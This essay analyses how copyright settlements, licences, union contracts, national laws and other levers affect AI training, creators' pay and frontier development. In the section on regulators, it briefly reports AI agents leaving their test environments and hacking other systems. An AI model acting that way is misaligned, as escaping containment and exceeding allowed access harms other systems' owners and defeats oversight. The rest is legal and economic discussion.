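American newspapers need not share AI licensing income with their staff, but *Le Monde* has agreed to pass a quarter of its own to its journalists. French journalists have some bargaining power because the 2019 law that created a neighbouring right for press publishers also entitled journalists to a fair share of the proceeds.

The best-documented licence for books dates from late 2024, when HarperCollins offered some of its non-fiction authors a deal with an AI company, which press reports identified as Microsoft. The company would pay $5,000 per title for a three-year licence, split equally between author and publisher, and each author could refuse. The author's $2,500 was more than an author's half of a *Bartz* payment, but the licence covered future training, while *Bartz* paid for past piracy.

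### The record labels, Suno and Udio

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued the AI music companies Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. Each settlement came with a licence for new services. Sony had settled with neither company by June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

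Suno then licensed music from BMG and from Believe, which distributes independent artists' music. On 9 September 2026 it launched its v6 models and retired the old ones. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reports that Suno trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and on records of which of two generated songs users preferred. Suno said the data included nothing from Universal or Sony. It has also limited how many songs subscribers can download.

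Universal and Sony sued again within ten days. They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on their music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Round Hill, a music publisher seeking damages it says could reach $1 billion, has said it does not intend to settle with Suno.

The labels have disclosed little about how much performers will receive. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reports that the labels get part of Suno's revenue and decide how to divide it among their artists. The rates are secret, as are the names of the artists who have agreed to take part.

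This secrecy has already led to a lawsuit. On 5 June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, the union Petrillo once led, sued Universal and Warner in New York. Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing* reports the union's claim that the labels broke its collective agreement by licensing recordings to AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them. The union relies on a rule in the agreement about payment for new uses of a recording, according to the Swedish news report *Musikjättar stäms över AI-pengar* (Nyheter24, 2026). Universal said it wanted to negotiate. Warner said it was disappointed and later asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit*.

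The union is again using a labour contract to claim money that copyright law gives to the labels. Unlike the trust fund of 1948, this claim covers only musicians who played on the licensed recordings. A pianist who has lost hotel work to AI-generated background music would gain nothing unless she had also played on those recordings.

| Agreement | Known price | Known share for writers or performers |
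|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* settlement | About $3,127 a book | Half by default, all if the author holds the rights |
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 a book for three years | Half, if the author agrees |
| *New York Times* and Amazon | Reportedly $20 million to $25 million a year | None disclosed |
| *Le Monde*'s AI licences | Undisclosed | A quarter for journalists |
| Suno with Warner, BMG and Believe | Part of Suno's revenue, rate undisclosed | Each label decides |
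| Udio with Universal and Warner | Undisclosed | In dispute with the musicians' union |

### Whether licensing can protect jobs

Licensing may make payments fairer without protecting jobs. Slater argues that a company that can save money by replacing an illustrator with an image generator will do so whether or not the generator's developer paid for its training data. Record labels may also replace workers with AI, since they own large catalogues and could use them to train tools that cut their recording costs.

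Suno's v6 is good evidence for this view. After signing licences with several record companies, Suno described its new models as more capable than the old ones. A composer of advertising jingles who was losing commissions to the earlier models now competes with a better, licensed one.

Slater also argues that the payments would be tiny. His example is Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Stability AI commercialised in 2022. Developers trained it on more than 2 billion images, and investors valued the company at about $1 billion. If the company had paid its entire value to the owners of the images, they would have received a single payment of about $0.50 an image, so an illustrator with 400 pictures in the data would have got about $200.

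Slater's former employer, Google, would save a great deal of money if training needed no licence. His arithmetic is correct, but image generators train on so many works that the payment for each is unusually small. Suno has said in court that its earlier models trained on tens of millions of recordings, and investors valued the company at $2.45 billion in November 2025. If it used 50 million recordings, the same method gives $49 a recording. A musician with 40 tracks would get $1,960 if Suno's investors kept nothing and no label took a cut. That is much more than $200, but a single payment of that size would not replace a career.

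Books have earned more per work because the *Bartz* payment reflects the statutory damages Anthropic could have owed for piracy, not the value each book added to a model. A developer that buys its books avoids that risk, so the settlement is a poor guide to what an ordinary training licence would cost.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, thinks stronger copyright would not raise most creators' incomes. He compares it to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bullies will also take. A few large publishers, labels and platforms buy most creative work, so their standard contracts can require creators to sign over any new right. The *New York Times* demanded rights from its freelancers in this way while they were still suing it over their old articles.

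Doctorow would rather let creative workers bargain collectively across whole industries. He also defends the American rule that work made entirely by a machine gets no copyright. Under that rule, a studio that wants copyright in its films must keep some people involved in making them. This gives employers a reason to hire people, though perhaps not many, since a few writers might contribute enough to secure the copyright.

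In *Part 2* of an essay for the Indian law blog SpicyIP, Agrawal objects to the whole approach because copyright covers separate works, while displacement takes away a role. He writes that a person can own a song but not "being someone who makes songs for a living". He gives the example of telephone operators. The occupation employed 350,000 American women at its peak and now employs fewer than 1,500 people, and a property right in their expertise would not have kept the switchboards open.

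Agrawal prefers social insurance, help with changing occupation and public funding for the arts, partly because nobody can make a worker sign these away. He represents an AI company without charge in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI in Delhi. His argument is strongest for people who don't own the copyright in their work, such as staff illustrators. It offers little to an author who wants to be paid now for books a company has copied, since governments may never adopt the programmes he recommends.

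### Consent, bargaining power and later income

Many creators who object to unlicensed training mainly want to be able to refuse it, so a payment of $0.50 does not address their objection. In October 2024 the composer Ed Newton-Rex, who had resigned from Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, published a one-sentence statement saying that unlicensed training threatened creators' livelihoods and "must not be permitted". More than 10,000 people signed it within days. Slater describes another protest, in which more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios to oppose British plans for a copyright exception.

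A copyright owner can refuse to license a work, but when a label owns a musician's recordings, the label usually decides, unless her contract says otherwise. HarperCollins let each author decide, and Warner said its artists could choose whether Suno's users could generate songs with their names and voices. Other publishers and labels are not required to offer the same choice.

Creators also value the right to refuse because it gives them something to trade, as the record companies' right did for British musicians under needletime. Refusing would slow AI only if developers needed the withheld works. Suno released v6 without the catalogues of the two largest record companies, Universal and Sony, which suggests that developers can do without them. That evidence would be weaker if the companies proved that Suno had used their music.

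The third reply is that these rights may earn income that nobody can yet estimate. The film studios wanted to ban the Betamax, but within a few years they were earning more from home video than from cinemas. A right that seems worth $0.50 today could be worth more if AI services become very profitable. Owners would miss that gain if they accepted fixed fees such as the two cents of 1909. The HarperCollins licence expires after three years, so its price can rise, and the labels receive a share of Suno's revenue.

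Doctorow's objection is weaker when the law requires performers to be paid directly. Internet radio stations in the United States can play recordings under a compulsory licence. By statute, half the money goes to the owner of the recording, 45 per cent to the featured artists and 5 per cent to session musicians and singers. The label never holds the performers' half, so it cannot withhold it. Congress could divide a payment for AI training in the same way, although musicians who have never recorded would still get nothing.

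### How countries treat training

Governments that change their copyright law have to decide whether owners may refuse to let AI developers copy their work, and whether developers must pay. Several countries have created exceptions that allow copying without permission or payment.

Since 2019, Japan has had one of the broadest copyright exceptions for AI training. A company may copy works, even for profit, as long as it isn't copying them so that someone can enjoy the thoughts or feelings the works express. Copying novels to train a model generally qualifies. The exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Official guidance from 2024 gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. Under the same guidance, training a model to reproduce the creative expression in particular works may also fall outside the exception.

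Singapore followed in 2021 with an exception for computational data analysis. The developer must have lawful access to the work, so a publisher can still charge for a subscription. But the subscription contract cannot forbid the analysis, so in that respect the rule is even less favourable to owners than Japan's.

Under a compromise the European Union adopted in 2019, research organisations may mine works they can lawfully access, and companies may do so too unless the owner has reserved the right. For online works, the reservation should be machine-readable. Owners who opt out can refuse companies or charge them a fee, but companies can mine everyone else's work without paying.

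Opting out is easier for a large publisher than for an illustrator whose pictures appear on dozens of clients' websites. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit that assembled the image data used to train Stable Diffusion, after it downloaded one of his pictures from an agency's website. The site's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court held that these terms did not count as a machine-readable reservation of rights in 2021, when LAION made its copy.

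In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, without owners being able to refuse. Developers would pay royalties once they made money from their systems. A government-appointed panel would set the rate as a share of revenue, and a single body would collect the money and distribute it through the societies that represent each kind of creator. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented and asked for a copyright exception instead.

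The proposal resembles the American piano-roll licence of 1909, except that payments set as a share of revenue would rise with prices, and Indian authors would lose a power to refuse that they may already have. Critics can also point to the Berne Convention, which allows exceptions to the right to copy only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal use of a work or unreasonably harm the author.

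Britain allows copying for data analysis only in non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a European-style exception with an opt-out, and musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against it. Of respondents to the online consultation, 88 per cent wanted to require developers to get a licence in every case and 3 per cent supported the government's plan. Campaigners had organised many of the responses, so these percentages do not measure public opinion. In March 2026 the government said it no longer favoured the plan. British owners keep their exclusive right, but under the London ruling in Getty's case a developer can avoid it by training abroad.

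Australia's government ruled out a copyright exception for data mining in October 2025 and began discussing paid licensing instead. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, a Copyright Alliance digest (Harfield, 2026), reports that opposition to an Australian proposal on AI and copyright grew that month.

| Place | Can an owner refuse? | Must a developer pay? | Nearest older form |
|---|---|---|---|
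| Japan | Rarely | No | Piano rolls before 1909 |
| Singapore | No, once the developer has lawful access | Only for access | Piano rolls before 1909 |
| European Union | Yes, by opting out | Only if the owner opts out and agrees a price | Exclusive right for owners who claim it |
| Britain, for commercial training | Yes | If the owner agrees a price | Exclusive right |
| Australia, before any new law | Yes | If the owner agrees a price | Exclusive right |
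| India, under the 2025 proposal | No | Yes, a share of revenue | Compulsory licence |

None of these countries has adopted a levy, the only older form that can easily pay people who own no copyright. Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, has proposed one on AI systems whose output can replace human work. Collecting societies would use the money to support human authors. Because the levy would fall on output, a developer could not escape it by training in Japan or using only licensed data. Like the American musicians' fund, the societies would face the problem of choosing recipients when nobody can prove who lost work to the machine.

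### Rights over voices and faces

Several legislatures have recently strengthened people's rights over their own voices. These rights can protect even a performer who has signed away every recording. American courts had already protected some famous voices for decades. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over a commercial in which another singer imitated her. Copyright could not have helped her, because Ford had a licence for the song and had not used her recording.

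Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives everyone a property right in their voice, including simulations of it. It also lets people sue the makers of tools whose main purpose is producing unauthorised copies of a person's voice or likeness. Record companies can enforce the right for artists they have under exclusive contract. The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in Congress in 2025, proposed a similar national right.

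These exclusive rights initially belong to the person who does the work. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr for $1,200 and $400, to buyers who said they were for research or testing. The actors later heard what they believed were clones of their voices, which the AI company Lovo was selling under other names. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of their copyright claims, partly because copyright in a recording does not cover an imitation of the voice, but let them proceed under state consumer protection law and state law on the commercial use of a person's voice. In September 2026 Jason Isbell and three other musicians made a related claim against Suno, alleging that it had exploited their names and likenesses without consent.

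Likeness rights do not protect an occupation. If Lehrman's claims succeed, Lovo could not lawfully sell a copy of his voice without his consent, but it could still sell a synthetic voice that resembles nobody's. An audiobook publisher that wants a pleasant, unfamiliar narrator may find the synthetic voice just as useful, and Lehrman would lose the job either way.

California has come closest to addressing the lost job itself. A provision of its Labor Code, in force since January 2025, covers contract terms that let a company use a digital replica in place of work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably clearly and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. A well-advised actor can still agree to be replaced, but she has a chance to negotiate a price first.

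## Which levers restrict AI training and deployment

The disputes from 1891 to 2015 suggest four predictions about copyright and AI, including frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Each prediction can fail:

1. Copyright will put a price on AI more often than it stops it. This is wrong if more disputes end with a service closing than with a payment.
2. Copyright will close small companies and the owner's direct competitors before it closes large developers. This is wrong if a company the size of OpenAI has to close a service first.
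3. Copyright will change what products do more than what developers train. This is wrong if owners get models withdrawn or retrained more often than they get filters.
4. Workers will gain most where employers still need their labour. This is wrong if displaced workers do better through copyright than employed workers do through their unions.

Anyone stating these predictions in December 2026 already knows some of the results, so a good match with those results is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. Most of the lawsuits are also unfinished. Noti-Victor and Tang (2026), in *The Secret Weapon Against AI Dominance*, counted more than 90 lawsuits by creators against AI companies in April, and Harfield counts eight new ones in November.

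### Payments and closures

More of the best-known disputes that have ended led to payment than to a company closing. Anthropic settled with the owners of pirated books, Udio with Universal and Warner, and Suno with Warner. All three AI companies stayed in business, but Ross closed. Two other results fit neither half of the prediction, because Meta defeated thirteen authors' claim over training and Getty won almost nothing from Stability AI in London. Sony and Google had also paid nothing, so the first prediction should have allowed for cases where the copier doesn't have to pay.

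None of these disputes produced an order halting the training of a frontier model. The most direct attempt came from music publishers suing Anthropic over lyrics. They asked Judge Eumi Lee to bar the company from training on their songs while the case continued, and she refused in March 2025. A developer may still have postponed a training run on its lawyers' advice without disclosing it.

TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* sets out Lee's reasons. The publishers had not clearly listed the lyrics they wanted covered, and the list might have included songs not yet written. They also had no specific evidence that Anthropic's training had made it harder to sell licences to other developers. Even if it had, Lee thought damages could make up the loss later, and a court grants this kind of early order only for harm that money cannot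 repair. Brittain reported for Reuters that she also objected to being asked to "define the contours of a licensing market" before anyone had settled whether training was fair use.

Her reasoning exposes a problem for owners who want to stop training. Lost licence fees are often their best evidence of harm, but a later payment can make up for those. An owner who argues that training has a market price is in effect arguing that an injunction is unnecessary.

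### Settlements beside revenue and computing bills

Whether a cost slows a developer depends on the developer's revenue and other spending. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that its revenue had passed a rate of $5 billion a year. At that rate, the $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement equalled less than four months of revenue. By February 2026 the company put the rate at $14 billion, which made the settlement equal to less than six weeks of revenue. In November 2025 Anthropic also committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, twenty times the settlement.

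The situation is different for smaller companies and for larger claims. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Suno had annual revenue of about $200 million. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion during 2025.

| Payment or claim | Amount | Share of the developer's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic | $1.5 billion, agreed | About 30% at the August 2025 rate |
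| Round Hill's suit, Suno | Up to $1 billion, claimed | About 500% |
| News publishers' suit, OpenAI | $8.1 billion, if every work earned the ordinary minimum | About 40% |

The last two rows are claims, and owners often win or settle for much less. But a claim can hurt a company before any ruling, because investors and lenders have to consider it.

Computing costs can lead a company to close a product even without copyright restrictions. In March 2026 OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its video generator. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) repeats a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day generating users' videos. At that rate, it would have spent as much as the whole *Bartz* settlement in 100 days. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, OpenAI mentioned a need to focus and growing demand for computing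 power.

Sora also had one of the best licences in the industry, but that didn't make the service worth running. Disney had agreed to let Sora's users generate characters such as Mickey Mouse and Cinderella, and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), OpenAI was to pay for the characters in stock warrants, which are rights to buy its shares, rather than cash.

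### Which companies closed or held back

Ross, a small company that wanted to replace Westlaw, fits the second prediction well. It said in December 2020 that the lawsuit had kept it from raising more money, according to LawNext's *Legal Research Company ROSS to Shut Down Under Pressure of Thomson Reuters* (2020). Ross dismissed its staff and arranged for customers to move to one of three competitors. Thomson Reuters bought one of the three, Casetext, for $650 million in 2023.

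Ross closed four years before a court first ruled against it on fair use. The cost of the case and the uncertainty about its result were enough to shut the company down, so a count of injunctions and damages understates copyright's effect on small firms.

Suno and Udio fit the prediction badly. They compete with record companies at least as directly as Ross did with Westlaw, yet both were still operating two years after the labels sued them. Suno could raise money during the litigation, and it had music that Warner wanted to profit from. Being able to pay for lawyers and licences seems to matter more than whether a company competes with the copyright owner.

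ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a partial exception in the other direction because it is one of the world's largest internet companies. It launched its video model Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026, and clips featuring Hollywood stars and characters soon went viral. Disney accused ByteDance of using Disney characters without permission to train and run the model. ByteDance had planned to release the model abroad in mid-March, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*. TechNode's *ByteDance pauses global launch of Seedance 2.0 after Hollywood copyright disputes* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had paused the release.

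ByteDance held back Seedance 2.0 only briefly. CapCut, ByteDance's video-editing service, lists the release dates in *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026). Paying users in several countries, including Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico, had the model by 25 March. Europe followed on 28 March, Japan on 31 March and the United States on 7 April. Complaints from several of the largest film companies therefore seem to have delayed the release by about three weeks in America and less elsewhere.

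### Filters, download limits and characters

The lyrics case also led to a restriction on the product. Before Lee ruled on training, Anthropic agreed to keep the filters meant to stop its existing models from reproducing the publishers' lyrics. Anthropic already called any failure of these filters a "bug", so the agreement mainly prevented it from removing them, and Claude could still write a new song in an old style.

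Music generators gave up more. When Udio settled with Universal in October 2025, it immediately stopped users from downloading the songs they had made. After complaints, it reopened downloads for 48 hours. Universal wanted the songs to stay inside Udio's service, where they could not compete on Spotify. Under its deal with Warner, Suno agreed to end downloads for free users and cap them for subscribers. These limits restrict competition more directly than a lyric filter does, because they apply even to new songs that copy nobody.

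Before ByteDance released Seedance abroad, it added controls so that CapCut would block videos made from images of real faces and prevent the unauthorised generation of copyrighted characters (The Next Web, 2026). The film studios' trade association had complained about AI versions of Shrek, SpongeBob, Darth Vader and Deadpool. OpenAI had made a similar concession in October 2025, when, within days of the Sora app's launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners more control over their characters.

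Some of these protections may make displacement worse. ByteDance's cloud business offered approved customers a library of more than 10,000 virtual people, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100 countries*. An advertiser who cannot upload a photograph of a real model can use one of these instead, which avoids copying anyone's face but also removes the need to hire a model.

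European law may come to make the same distinction between products and training. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, an advisory opinion for the EU's Court of Justice, Szpunar (2026) considered a publisher's complaint about Google's Gemini chatbot. He thought the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on this publisher's articles. He still found that applying the EU's data-mining exception to training would not unreasonably harm rights owners. But he treated fetching a news article to answer a user's question as an online use of the article, which the press publishers' right may restrict.

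Suno's v6 is the clearest evidence against the third prediction, because pressure from the record labels changed both the training data and the models Suno offers. Retraining a music generator costs far less than retraining a frontier language model, and a few companies own most of the recordings it needs. No frontier developer is known to have withdrawn a language model and started again on licensed text.

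### What writers and actors won in 2023 and 2026

Hollywood's unions offer the best test of the fourth prediction, because the studios still needed union members. Writers struck for 148 days in 2023 (DLA Piper, 2023). Many feared that studios would generate a first draft with AI and hire a writer only to revise it (*Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, 2023). Revising a script pays much less than writing one.

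The contract dealt with that fear through pay and credit. A studio could still generate a draft with AI, but the draft did not count as literary or source material, so a writer who worked from it kept the pay and credit of a first writer. The studio had to disclose any AI material it handed over and could not make a writer use AI. The guild's summary appears in Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned*, but that title is too strong, because the contract still allowed studios to use AI and only removed much of the saving from doing so.

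Actors won different terms after their own strike that year, because a studio can copy an actor's face and voice. Most of their rules cover "digital replicas", computer-generated copies of a particular performer. The 2026 contracts run for four years. Screen Daily reports that 91.4 per cent of the actors who voted approved theirs.

| Issue | 2023 contracts | 2026 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written drafts | Cannot reduce a writer's pay or credit | Same |
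| Requiring a writer to use AI | Forbidden | Same |
| Licensing scripts to train AI | Writers' union reserved its right to object | Written notice, and a discussion if the union asks |
| Licensing performances to train AI | No notice required | Written notice, and a discussion if the union asks |
| Replica a studio makes for a film | Actor must consent | Same, even if the studio made it from ordinary footage without a scan |
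| Replica the studio did not make | Consent, at any agreed price | At least the daily rate, plus repeat payments |
| Dubbing an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent, for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Wholly synthetic performer | Notice and bargaining | Must bring "significant additional value" to the film |

The 2026 terms come from the WGA, the writers' union, and from Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

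The training clauses are weak. Neither union can veto a licence, and a discussion about payment need not result in payment. The actors' clause covers only licences that a studio sells to an unaffiliated company with a public, commercial AI system. The clause doesn't require a studio to tell the actors when it trains its own model on its own films.

Actors who appear in advertisements got better terms. Their 2025 contract requires consent before anyone trains AI on a performer's data, according to SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. An advertiser that uses a replica to create a new performance must also pay one and a half times the normal session fee, so the replica saves nothing on that fee.

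The rule on synthetic performers requires a studio to show that an invented character adds something a replica of a real actor could not, so lower cost is a poor justification. If the studio breaks the rule, an arbitrator can award more than the wages it saved. But the test is worded only as a statement of what studios "intend", and nobody yet knows how arbitrators will read "significant additional value".

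The actors did not get the levy that people had expected them to demand. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* describes a proposal known as the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character promoted as an actress. A studio using a synthetic performer would have paid a union fund what it would have paid a person. Two studio sources called it a nonstarter. The proposal resembled the musicians' record fund of the 1940s, but record companies paid that fund at most a few cents a disc, while the Tilly Tax would have cancelled the studio's saving on wages.

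Another clause in the 2026 contract forbids studios from using an actor's replica during a strike if the actor would have had to consent and could have refused to work. Without it, a studio could use replicas to outlast a strike, much as record companies used stockpiled recordings during the 1942 musicians' strike.

It is unclear whether these contracts have saved jobs. The 2023 terms protect writers whom studios hire but don't require studios to hire any. The writers' union says an "industry contraction" has reduced the number of jobs and strained its health fund. Most writers' minimum rates rose by only 1.5 per cent in the first year of the 2026 deal.

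Comparing dollar amounts would count against the fourth prediction. Authors and publishers are dividing about $1.4 billion from *Bartz*, and neither union's summary gives a total value for its AI terms. But the *Bartz* money is for past piracy, while the union contracts apply the next time an employer considers using a machine.

### Works without a human author

Work made entirely by a machine cannot be copyrighted in the United States, a rule Doctorow defends, and this gives studios another reason to keep people involved. In 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court agreed in March 2025 that American copyright requires a human author, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

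Noti-Victor and Tang expect this rule to matter more for creative jobs than the lawsuits over training will. The rule makes fully automated works less valuable, since anyone may copy a film that has no copyright, but unlike the lawsuits, it gives nobody a payment.

Suppose a studio expects $200 million from a film and could save $2 million by replacing its writers with AI. If that creates even a 2 per cent chance of losing the copyright and all the income, the expected loss is $4 million, twice the saving. An advertising agency that replaces a $5,000 jingle has less to lose, because the advertisement runs for six weeks and the client barely cares if somebody copies the tune afterwards. The risk of losing copyright is therefore likely to protect work on films and novels better than work on jingles, stock illustrations or hotel music, where AI can already do much of the job.

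The 2 per cent figure is invented, and the risk may be smaller in practice. Copyright would still cover what human actors, a director and an editor contributed to a film, even if a machine wrote the script. The Copyright Office said in January 2025 that typing instructions into an AI system is not normally enough for authorship, but that a person can own her changes to the output and her arrangement of it. According to Noti-Victor and Tang, courts had not yet decided how much AI material a work can contain before it loses protection.

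There is little direct evidence that studios keep writers for this reason. The rule also varies by country. Britain's 1988 copyright statute gives 50 years of protection to computer-generated works with no human author, although the government consulted in 2024 on abolishing this protection.

### Chips, regulators and companies' own decisions

Copyright is only one way to restrict AI, and some others have affected frontier developers more directly. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not a shortage of money. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, which Chinese officials had encouraged it to use instead of Nvidia's.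 The delay had more than one cause, but no copyright claim is known to have delayed the training of a leading model.

Chips are a stronger lever than books because they are harder to replace. A developer that cannot use one publisher's books can train on others, just as Suno trained on other music without two of the three largest record labels, but few companies can make the most advanced chips. Even so, the American government has partly replaced its ban with a charge on sales. Nvidia agreed in August 2025 to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from certain chips sold to China, and in December President Trump said it could sell a more powerful one in return for a 25 per cent cut. In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

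Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The law that grants these powers also requires developers to have a policy for respecting European copyright, including owners' opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission can therefore act on copyright without waiting for an owner to sue. But its first big cases may concern hacking by AI agents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after agents left their test environments and hacked other systems.

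American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither state requires developers to get permission before they train a model.

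On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, so the plaintiffs don't need to own a copyright. But since 2004 a private plaintiff under the main statute has had to show that it lost money or property. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending staff time responding to the practice. The nonprofits may therefore get further than the Gloucester schoolmasters did, though a judge would still have to decide that building a frontier model is an unfair business practice.

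The longest announced delay to a frontier training run was the developer's own decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic can end the delay at any time, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, no doubt partly because smaller-scale research continued.

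| Lever | Known effect on training | Known effect on products |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright claims | Suno retrained on licensed music | Filters, download limits, a short delay for Seedance |
| Union contracts | Notice of some licences | Pay, credit and consent rules in Hollywood |
| Human-author rule | None | Possible deterrent to full automation |
| Chip export controls | Contributed to a reported delay at DeepSeek | Fewer advanced chips for running models in China |
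| EU powers | Copyright policies and data summaries | Investigations reportedly planned |
| State safety laws | Published safety frameworks | Incident reports |
| Unfair-practices suit | Undecided | Undecided |
| Anthropic's own decision | At least six weeks' delay | New frontier models held back from general release |
| Computing costs | Not known | Helped end Sora |

### What could break the pattern

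An injunction would restrict training most directly, but winning the case would not guarantee one. The US Supreme Court decided in 2006, in a patent dispute involving eBay, that an owner must still show that money is an inadequate remedy, and courts apply the same test to copyright. A publisher that has sold training licences to other developers would struggle to meet that test. A novelist who has refused every offer would have a better argument, although a court might hesitate to stop a whole model for one novel. A Munich court granted GEMA an injunction against OpenAI in 2025, but it covered the lyrics to nine songs and was open to appeal.

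A court could also order a developer to destroy a model, as the *New York Times* requested in its 2023 complaint. The judge would first have to treat the model's weights as infringing copies or as equipment for making them, and courts in London and Munich have disagreed about whether weights can be a copy. Outside copyright, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models in 2021 because it had built them from users' pictures without proper consent.

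An order to destroy AI models would have less effect the longer the case took. The *Times* case is still undecided after three years, and OpenAI has since replaced the models the newspaper complained about. Destroying them now would do OpenAI little harm unless the order also covered newer models trained on the same articles. If it did, OpenAI might have to train again without the articles, which would take months and use computing power it wants for other things.

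Statutory damages are the most likely way for copyright to do more than set a price for using protected works. The news publishers' claims against OpenAI would come to $8.1 billion at the ordinary minimum, $324 billion at the ordinary maximum and $1.62 trillion at the maximum for wilful infringement. The rules on registration and compilations would reduce these figures, and a judge could also choose an amount near the minimum.

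A large award could hurt OpenAI before an appeals court reviews it. A company that loses normally has to post a bond or other security to avoid paying while it appeals. OpenAI might be able to do that for an award of $8.1 billion, but not for one of $324 billion. If it couldn't, the publishers would have to choose between bankrupting a company that could pay them for years and accepting a smaller sum. Anthropic faced a milder version of this risk in 2025 and settled about six weeks after Judge Alsup let the authors sue as a class.

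## Whether copyright pressure makes developers safer

The size of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement depended on how many eligible books the company had downloaded. Anthropic would have owed the same amount whether or not Claude could teach a terrorist to make a virus. Copyright liability depends on what a developer copied rather than on what its model can do and who can use it, which determine how dangerous the model is. A developer could train a dangerous model on scientific papers and computer code that anyone may copy, and owe nothing.

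### How much safety work a developer pays for

Suppose a developer chooses how much work, s, to put into safety, and wants to make this sum as large as possible:

R − C(s) − p(s)H − L

Here R is the developer's revenue, C(s) is the cost of the safety work, and L is the copyright bill. The chance of a serious accident, p(s), falls as s rises, and H is what the developer would have to pay after an accident.

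The developer should keep adding safety work until another dollar of it would save less than a dollar in expected accident costs. The best level of safety work, s, therefore satisfies C′(s) = −p′(s)H. The copyright bill, L, does not appear in that condition because the developer owes the same amount however much safety work it does.

In the invented example below, an accident normally costs the developer $1,000 million. The last four columns show the developer's total expected costs, and its best choice is the row with the lowest total. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

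| Safety spending | Chance of accident | No copyright bill | Copyright bill of 600 | Same bill, only 400 left to lose | No bill, accident costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 700 | 640 | 200 |
| 10 | 6% | 70 | 670 | 634 | 130 |
| 20 | 4% | 60 | 660 | 636 | 100 |
| 30 | 3.2% | 62 | 662 | 643 | 94 |

With no copyright bill to pay, the developer does best by spending $20 million on safety. A $600 million bill adds the same amount to the total cost of every option, so $20 million is still best. Doubling the cost of an accident raises the best amount to $30 million, so stricter liability for accidents could improve safety when a copyright bill would not.

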